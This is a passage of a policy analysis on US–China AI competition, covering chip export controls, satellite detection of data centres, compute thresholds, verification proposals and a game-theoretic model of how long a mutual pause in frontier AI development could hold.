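| Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips | Barred | Some evidence that developers have used Blackwell chips anyway |
| H200 chips | Licences, case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping; Beijing restricts imports |
| Computing time abroad | Data centres' chips need a licence above about 750 H200s' worth | Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 |
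| Chips diverted through South-East Asia or Brazil | Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies | Too early to tell |
| Weights of open models | No licence needed | Free to download |

### Have the controls slowed China?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the evidence is indirect. The reaction of Chinese businesses is one sign that the controls hurt. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule, but it would have little reason to complain if the rule had no effect.

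Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored only slightly lower on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, at 148 against 150. A shortage of chips may explain why Moonshot used so much less computation. But if better methods, distillation or both can make up for most of an elevenfold difference, denying a rival chips delays its models by months rather than years.

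The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, the short lag partly reflects poor enforcement, and stricter controls might lengthen it. The new rule should make training harder. At ordinary efficiency, 750 H200s would take seven or eight months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, and Chinese developers would struggle to keep up at that speed without other chips.

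Critics argue that the controls help China build its own chip industry. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* quotes Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, as saying that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". Huang wanted to sell chips to China, but Beijing's behaviour gives his argument some support. Chinese companies need more computing power, yet Beijing has held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell. It wants the companies to buy domestic chips, which James reports now dominate the Chinese market.

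In TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, Bessent instead attributes the "paucity of orders" for H200s to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that demand existed and Beijing blocked it. A government that turns away good chips to protect worse ones accepts slower AI development now in return for independence later. China might have made that trade without American controls, because it was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022. Beijing also worried that the H200s, which passed through the United States on their way to China, might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

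The controls therefore probably delay China for a limited time and give it more reason to shorten the delay. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in such inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, though Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this figure.

Chip controls are likely to affect China's armed forces less than its companies. An army can claim priority for whatever chips the country has, and a model that guides a drone needs far fewer of them than a chatbot with a hundred million users. The controls might do more to limit military uses that depend on the largest models, such as automated cyberattacks or the analysis of large amounts of intelligence.

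### Do the controls help or hinder an agreement?

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the remote-access rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). An obvious one was to resume China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, whose suspension was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Yet within three days of the rule's release, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. The controls did not prevent talks, at least on commitments that required little of either side.

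A limit on computing power would require much bigger concessions, and export controls may make it harder to negotiate. Beijing would be agreeing to a cap while Washington was trying to keep China behind, which is how Germany saw Churchill's offer of a naval holiday. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, leaving outsiders no sales records to check. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve their atmosphere, according to TAG24. That would probably help with hotlines, but negotiators could hardly discuss a cap on computing without discussing chips.

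The United States could instead offer to relax its controls in exchange for Chinese limits it could verify. The offer would reward Beijing for restraint, but it would work only while China still wanted American chips. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He tied the sales to the age of the chips, not to any limit on China's military AI.

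## What could states limit and check without a treaty?

Without a treaty, no state has to admit inspectors or hand over its records. A government that wants to know whether its rival is showing restraint has to rely on satellites, trade records, spies and whatever the rival publishes. How much it can learn this way depends on what the two states are trying to limit.

### Large training runs

A training run is the weeks or months of computing that produce a model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips, and a building that holds so many is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how visible such buildings are at different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

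A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

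That was one test using public images, so intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the 10-megawatt figure applies only if nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state trying hard might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Satellites also show a building better than they show what happens inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Satellites show much less once a data centre is running. Counting the cooling equipment at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, gave a power estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

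A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. A rival could therefore see that a state had stopped building data centres, but not that it had stopped training. With the utilities' cooperation, the rival might also find some unlisted sites in electricity records. To learn what the chips were being used for, it would need access to the data centre or a well-placed spy.

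### Compute thresholds and why they erode

Most proposals to limit training use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run is banned or needs permission. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it exempts military AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare international agreements that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

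The choice of compute threshold determines what a rival has to find. At ordinary efficiency, 10,000 H100s do about 10²⁵ operations in a month. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 of them ten months, in a building that satellites would almost certainly detect unless its owner hid it. A run of 10²⁴ would take 1,000 chips one month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its ban at that lower level. It would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, though satellites could not find a cluster near that size.

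A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same threshold allows models that would originally have needed gᵗ times as much computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A fixed cap after two years allows the equivalent of | Time for a 10,000-chip job to need only 1,000 chips |
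|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 25 months |
| 6 times | 36 times as much | 15 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 7 months |

The last column matters most to a rival with satellites. Even at the slowest rate, a forbidden run shrinks in about two years from a size satellites usually detect to one they usually miss. Governments could agree to lower the cap every year, but after two years they would not know whether to divide the original cap by 9 or by 3,600, because the estimates differ so much.

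Developers can also use more computing after training. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, can match one trained with far more computing. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a thousandfold increase in the computing used to produce an answer can improve performance roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in training computing. In mathematics and coding, increasing the computing per answer by 100,000 to a million times can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Combined with two years of threefold annual gains, the hundredfold figure would let a model trained just under the cap perform like one trained with 900 times as much computing.

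This is expensive, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of the techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. A company with millions of customers could seldom afford to spend a thousand times more on each answer, but an army looking for one flaw in an enemy's air-defence software might be willing to. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every current threshold counts training and that none imposes duties on computing spent when someone uses a model.

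Retraining an existing model takes even less computing, typically under 1 per cent of what went into the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An army could turn an open model into a targeting aid without coming near any of these thresholds, and the small models that guide drones would probably never reach them. Like the chip controls, a cap on training would mainly affect the largest models, so it would not restrict most military AI.

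### Stocks of advanced chips

A limit on chips would apply regardless of what anyone trained with them, but outsiders have trouble counting them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located data centres that house only 15 per cent of the total. They think a more thorough search would still leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

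The uncertainty is worse for a single rival. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The difference would fill 300 data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

Smuggling accounts for part of the doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the smuggling investigators catch, which the estimate puts anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Mismatched trade records also hint at smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American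 group that investigates illicit networks, has traced other shipments through universities and middlemen in South-East Asia. This evidence shows that chips are reaching China, but a government could hardly use it to enforce a cap.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few companies dominate their production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China's production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. States would therefore miss fewer chips if they started counting now than if they waited until China had built up its industry.

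Even so, a cap on total stocks would need inspectors to count chips inside data centres, and some of the chips belong to armed forces. Barnett expects states to resist opening sensitive military sites. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt advanced AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

### Autonomous weapons and attacks on people

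Satellites can count warships and large drones parked in the open, but not small drones in a warehouse, and they cannot show what software any drone runs. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, warns that governments may find it harder to judge their rivals' military strength as it comes to depend more on software.

Access to factories would let inspectors count drones but not determine what the drones can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts on each side can check for themselves. For example, the sensor that identified banned Soviet missiles measured neutrons. AI has no comparable measurement, and researchers who try to predict a model's behavior by examining its internal workings do not yet have methods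 that other experts would accept as conclusive.

A ban on autonomous attacks on people would restrict how weapons are used, so evidence of violations would come from the battlefield. If a drone follows a running soldier while jamming blocks every radio frequency, it is probably steering itself, unless it trails a fibre-optic cable, as many drones in Ukraine do. An army that captures a drone intact can examine its software, though the next batch may run a different version. Firm proof that a human approved a particular attack would have to come from the attacker's own records, which no army is likely to share during a war because they would also reveal its tactics.

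### AI in nuclear command

A rival can see almost nothing of how a state uses AI in nuclear command, and no nuclear power would let foreign inspectors into the rooms where it would order a launch. Outsiders learn about this use mainly from documents that governments choose to publish. For example, Fujimoto and Benz note that JADC2, the American plan for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information and also aims to include nuclear command and communications.

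That plan is compatible with the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covers only the launch decision. But a president who decides on the basis of an AI system's warning of attack relies heavily on that system. A useful pledge would therefore have to cover warning and analysis too. Armed forces would have to give up more under such a pledge, because they want AI for those tasks.

*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that governments start by publishing their rules for AI that supports military decisions. A rival could then see whether the rules existed, ask about gaps and notice if a later edition dropped something, though it could not check whether officers followed the rules.

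### Daley's three warnings

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better technology could make agreement harder, even if it also helps with most of these problems. He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. The deal would warn each country of what the other is about to build, without capping anything. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to last.

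His argument runs as follows:

1. Monitoring reveals secrets. To check the size of a run, the joint body needs to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing, and which sites do national-security work.
2. Better analysis helps inspectors and spies alike. AI that can spot a hidden run in the records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them, especially in combination with satellite images and job advertisements. A country must also consider what future AI might extract from records it hands over today.
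3. No instrument can determine how much monitoring is adequate. Engineers can estimate the chance of missing a violation, but politicians decide whether to accept it, and opponents of an agreement can present any remaining doubt as proof that it is worthless.

A state that fears spying gives less access, which leaves more doubt. Critics use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the state's fear of spying.

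Daley illustrates the political choice with the talks on a full nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, not a finding from seismology. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, including how the inspections would work, and the treaty signed that August did not ban underground tests.

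Later events support him. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as governments had wanted in 1963. A comprehensive treaty did not follow until 1996, so the instruments were evidently no longer the obstacle.

Daley's feedback loop is less certain. Negotiators have sometimes escaped it by limiting something they could check without revealing much, as when SALT I capped launchers that satellites could already count. The loop is most likely where no such substitute exists, which may well be true of training runs. Daley wants monitoring that shows whether a state has complied and reveals as little else as possible, but he concedes that whether this can work against a determined state is still conjecture.

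### How much have researchers demonstrated?

The most detailed plan for such monitoring comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They describe six ways to check what large data centres are doing, each of which might in principle be enough by itself:

- Security features inside the chips record what the chips have run.
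- Devices on the cables between chips intercept the data passing through and compare it with what the operator declared.
- Sensors measure power use. Inspectors then repeat some of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match and that the declared work accounts for all the power.
- Whistleblower programmes reward employees who report violations.
- Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
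- Intelligence agencies use their own sources.

The three methods that rely on people are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picked loyal staff. The three that rely on hardware are not ready, because many of the devices do not exist yet and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these methods until engineers make substantial progress. The plan also covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it would not help with drones or targeting software.

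The demonstrations so far are modest. One is the satellite-image program, which had four misses. Another is a method for limiting what a check reveals, which Daley says researchers have shown to work on six narrow tasks. Neither involved a government trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars evading the monitors, and nobody has tested anything against such an opponent.

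Research has also concentrated on the easier part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals they compare pay most attention to monitoring known data centres and less to finding hidden ones. They expect efforts to find hidden centres to fail first as the necessary clusters shrink. As a last resort, inspectors can watch an operator switch off a data centre, but only if they have found it.

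### Testing the methods before an agreement

Governments can work on these gaps without first agreeing to limit anything. They did so with seismology, starting with the 1958 conference of experts in Geneva. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* recounts that Soviet delegates tried to add a promise to stop testing to the agenda and that Western delegates kept it technical, though politics influenced the discussions throughout. Britain proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025).

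More lasting work began in 1976, when Sweden asked the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the Geneva forum for arms talks, to create a group of experts on monitoring a test ban. The forum set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July. The group designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tested it in a series of technical trials. It held its thirty-second session in August 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Its third large test was running at full scale by January 1995, while diplomats negotiated the test-ban treaty, and the treaty's monitoring system drew on the group's work.

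The group's work gave negotiators a tested system to use when the end of the Cold War made the treaty possible. But seismologists had two advantages. Earthquakes gave them a constant supply of practice signals that nobody needed to keep secret, and the physics of the ground stayed the same for twenty years. AI researchers would have to practise on data centres that their owners guard closely, and a method that works on today's chips may not work on the next generation.

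Daley therefore recommends short rounds of testing, which could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose would suit these tests, so neither country would have to open a real data centre to inspection. One team could try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work while another tried to find it, and both could record what else the monitoring revealed.

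### Which limits could start informally?

The table gives rough judgements on where each kind of limit could begin.

| Object | What a rival can see alone | What it would need access to | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centres | Construction and approximate power | The chips inside | Informal restraint |
| Training runs above a threshold | Little beyond the building | Records of what the chips ran | Informal notices; negotiated access for a cap |
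| Stocks of advanced chips | New sales, roughly | Data centres, including military ones | Negotiated access |
| Large autonomous craft | Numbers kept in the open | Software | Informal restraint on numbers, whatever the software |
| Small autonomous drones | Very little | Factories, warehouses and software | No workable limit yet |
| AI in nuclear command | Published rules | Command centres | Declarations |
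| Autonomous attacks on people | Some evidence after an attack | Software and attack records | Declarations, which may not survive a war |

A halt to building very large data centres would be the easiest limit to monitor, but it would require one of the largest sacrifices. It would hold back civilian AI along with military AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any interest in that. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would require little sacrifice but would be impossible to check.

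The United States and China could notify each other of large training runs through the incident channel they agreed in September 2026, without inspectors or caps on the runs. Each government could compare the notices with the data centres it had watched its rival build, and ask about any huge new site that never appeared in one. It could not tell whether a notice understated the size of a run, and it would probably hear nothing about runs in buildings it had not found.

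## How long can a mutual pause hold?

A pause can become less safe even while both countries keep to it. Their AI models stay the same, but they keep adding chips that could be used to improve the models, so a country that broke the pause in its third year would advance faster than one that broke it in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates when this would make a pause break down. It covers frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) in general, not weapons or armed forces. Some of its inputs come from a published scenario and Gan chose the others for illustration, so its dates are not forecasts.

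### The scenario

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies publish their research.

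*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project calculates that a country training AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan takes several numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Only as an example, it also supposes that AI would need 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that AI takes over irreversibly.

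### How long a leader can stop alone

A follower advances in two ways in Gan's model. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through published methods, distillation or theft, which Gan groups together as diffusion. Let G be the gap in capability between the two, a the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the catch-up time follows in four steps:

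1. The gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG per month. The first part is constant, and the second gets smaller as the gap closes.
2. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a.
4. Writing u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

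Before the halt, a follower keeping pace with the leader moved at speed a + δG₀, so its lag in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing T* by this lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, this ratio would be 1, and a six-month lead would last six months. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the longer it takes to close the last part of the gap, because there is little left to copy.

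The AI Futures Project estimates that the lead would last twelve months, and Gan works backwards from that figure to the amount of copying it implies. If the lead is six months, u must be about 3.9, which means diffusion must account for about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. The follower then closes 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If the true lead were eight months, diffusion's share would be 58 per cent, and if it were four, 94 per cent. Nobody has measured this share directly.

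A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances by ν per month, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. As long as ν is at least a, the follower never overtakes, because it can't learn from the leader once it has drawn level. If ν is smaller, the follower overtakes unless the leader finishes first. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as models improve, the leader stays ahead by spending about 0.86 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But a leader that slows this much has almost no time to respond if the follower speeds up.

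The benefit of pausing alone depends heavily on whether the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. If it does, Gan's simulation puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent when both countries race, and 29 per cent when the leader pauses for twelve months while continuing safety research. If the follower's programme continues, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

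Some domestic rules backfire when the rival races. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent because it slows the leader late in the process, so the follower nearly catches up when the models are most dangerous.

Gan also compares ways to lengthen the twelve months. Halving diffusion, for example through better security against theft, adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months. This favours security over chip controls, but Gan does not estimate what either halving would cost or assess whether a government could achieve it.

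### The price of trust

An agreement could last longer than a lone halt because the follower stops too. In the agreement game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
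|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, both countries would advance, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes, without evidence, that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks out by advancing while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances.

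If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Suppose the monitors would find an active breakout m times a month on average, and the response window is w months. The chance of catching the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Monitoring has to pass two tests:

- It must deter. Cheating is not worthwhile if 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) is at most 2.5, which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
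- It must be cheap enough to accept. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27m. A country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

Both tests can be met only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, called the critical window. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

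At the start, the window is twelve months and, with these payoffs, deterrence needs only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That rate would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. To cut a cheating government's chance of success from 68 to 10 per cent, the two countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times the most that either would pay for. A cautious general might therefore reasonably reject a pause that passes both tests. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome even if the pause is possible.

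### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' models doesn't change, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to reach the leader's level.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
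|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it expects from racing, so neither would agree to pay for it.

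A fixed detection deadline for monitors fails for the same reason. A one-year deadline is just short enough on the first day of the pause. But if the follower breaks out at month 12 and the monitors find it ten months later, they have met the deadline even though the follower has already overtaken the leader. Negotiators could agree on a deadline that shortens over time, or schedule the restart earlier.

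The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one input at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, under verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
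| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research helps a mutual pause hold because it reduces risk only when both sides pause. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the assumed 10 per cent risk, which raises the value of pausing to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. Gan acknowledges that this calculation combines a simulated result with an invented probability, so it is stronger evidence that matched research helps than of how much it helps.

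Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. By month 31.8, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarts as planned, so that month does not mark a breakdown. If the pause were meant to last five years and monitoring cost half as much, the same equations would put the breakdown at about month 37.

### Testing the assumptions

Gan calculates how long the leader has to answer a breakout by the follower, but assumes that the follower has twelve months to answer a breakout by the leader. China would probably care more about the second number. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after twelve months of full-speed progress, and growing compute shortens that time too, the pause is worthwhile only until month 12.4.

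The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake while the leader waited out the full 36 months. Yet the leader would still finish first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster. A temporary lead therefore matters only if a country can use it before the other recovers, perhaps by disabling the other's data centres in a cyberattack. If only finishing first counted, the follower's breakout would achieve nothing in this example, and the model would greatly overstate the danger.

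In Gan's game, monitors never make mistakes, and everyone sees and believes their findings. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how a check could fail because of cheating, a cosmic ray or a fault in the monitors' own software. A cheater can blame a malfunction, and false alarms can end an honest pause. If false alarms had a 30 per cent chance of ending it, the value of pausing would fall from 2.5 to about 2.0, making cheating more tempting and monitoring less worthwhile. A government might also learn of a breakout from a spy it cannot risk exposing, and then struggle to convince anyone else.

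The cost of monitoring is hard to judge because Gan measures it in the same arbitrary units as survival and control. At the start, it uses up more than half of what each country gains from the pause, which looks high if the hardware is cheap. Kokotajlo thinks verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of data centres, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking only a random sample of records to keep costs down.

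But Gan's game counts only resources and leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Including them could easily reverse the result. The pause is impossible from the first day if the cost factor rises from 27 to more than 47, which would happen if the security cost were three-quarters as large as the resource cost.

Gan's game probably makes the pause look too fragile, because it assumes the follower can secretly run its whole research programme, whereas Plan A's inspectors would be watching nearly all its chips. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with only 1.5 per cent of its chips hidden would do its own research at about an eighth of the usual speed. By the formula for T*, it would then take about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. If the hidden share were nearer 5 per cent, as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of untraced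 chips suggests, catching up would still take about 22 months.

A third country would make the pause harder to sustain, because every participant has to find monitoring worthwhile and the monitoring has to deter whichever participant is most tempted to break the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that if Europe caught up with the leaders, the United States might have to rely on China to enforce the agreement against it, and the two could also break out together.

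### Would anyone answer a breakout?

Deterrence works in the game only if a side that catches the other cheating would rather race than keep waiting, so it fails if racing seems too dangerous. When Gan replaces the assumed 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race with the scenario's own 80 per cent, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to resume racing is then empty, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After about six months, safety research makes racing safe enough that the threat is credible again, but growing compute ends the pause at month 10.4.

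Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a different threat. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If sabotage left a caught cheater with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, deterrence in Gan's game would need about 35 per cent less monitoring. Plan A goes further by placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival can reach them. Their chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending a signal to continue.

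Forethought doubts that a victim of cheating would carry out the threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, expecting to lose its own, or it could race the United States instead. Destroying them would immediately hurt companies and citizens on both sides, and the United States might already have copied its new model elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack, whereas in Plan A it would discourage enforcement. A government that hesitated for a few days might also act too late.

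### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Forethought and Gan both worry about the build-up of compute. Forethought cites Plan A's figures, in which the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast, compared with about three times in Gan's model. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, progress that would once have taken a year might take about a day. Forethought adds that a cheater could almost immediately use any published methods that the agreement had banned, a possibility that Gan's model does not include.

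Most of that growth comes before the pause, however. Plan A's compute grows by only about 26 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040, while Gan assumes it quadruples every year. On the other hand, Gan's follower is six months behind with much less compute, and Plan A would leave the two countries nearly level. For countries that are exactly level, Gan gives the last month at which a pause is worth its cost as:

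(1/γ) ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1)/(e^(γw) − 1)]

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, Δ is the number of months of full-speed progress that makes a breakout decisive, and w is the critical window. With Gan's growth rate and a Δ of 12, the pause can hold until month 12.4. With Plan A's slower growth, it can hold until between month 22 and month 60. So the five-year pause would last only if compute grew as slowly as Plan A allows, or if monitoring were cheaper than Gan assumes. If six months of progress were decisive, the pause could not start.

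The obvious remedy is to stop adding chips, which in Gan's model would keep the catch-up time at twelve months for as long as the pause lasted. Forethought leans towards starting this way, with software improving slowly and no one building more chips, because governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also thinks running larger models is probably a safer way to increase capability than inventing methods whose reasoning people can't read.

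### A narrower military limit

Suppose instead that the two countries agreed only not to train models to choose human targets. Their civilian models would keep improving and their stocks of chips would keep growing. An army would therefore need less and less time to turn a civilian model into a forbidden one, even if chip numbers were frozen. That time might already be short, since retraining uses little compute. If the response window were one month, deterrence with Gan's payoffs would require 0.38 findings a month, about seven times the most that either country would pay for.

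A trained model alone would not give the side that broke the pause a decisive advantage. It would still have to build drones and train crews, which could take years and would be partly visible. The other side would have kept its own civilian models and chips, so it could also respond quickly. It would probably have much longer to respond to drones than to cyberattacks.

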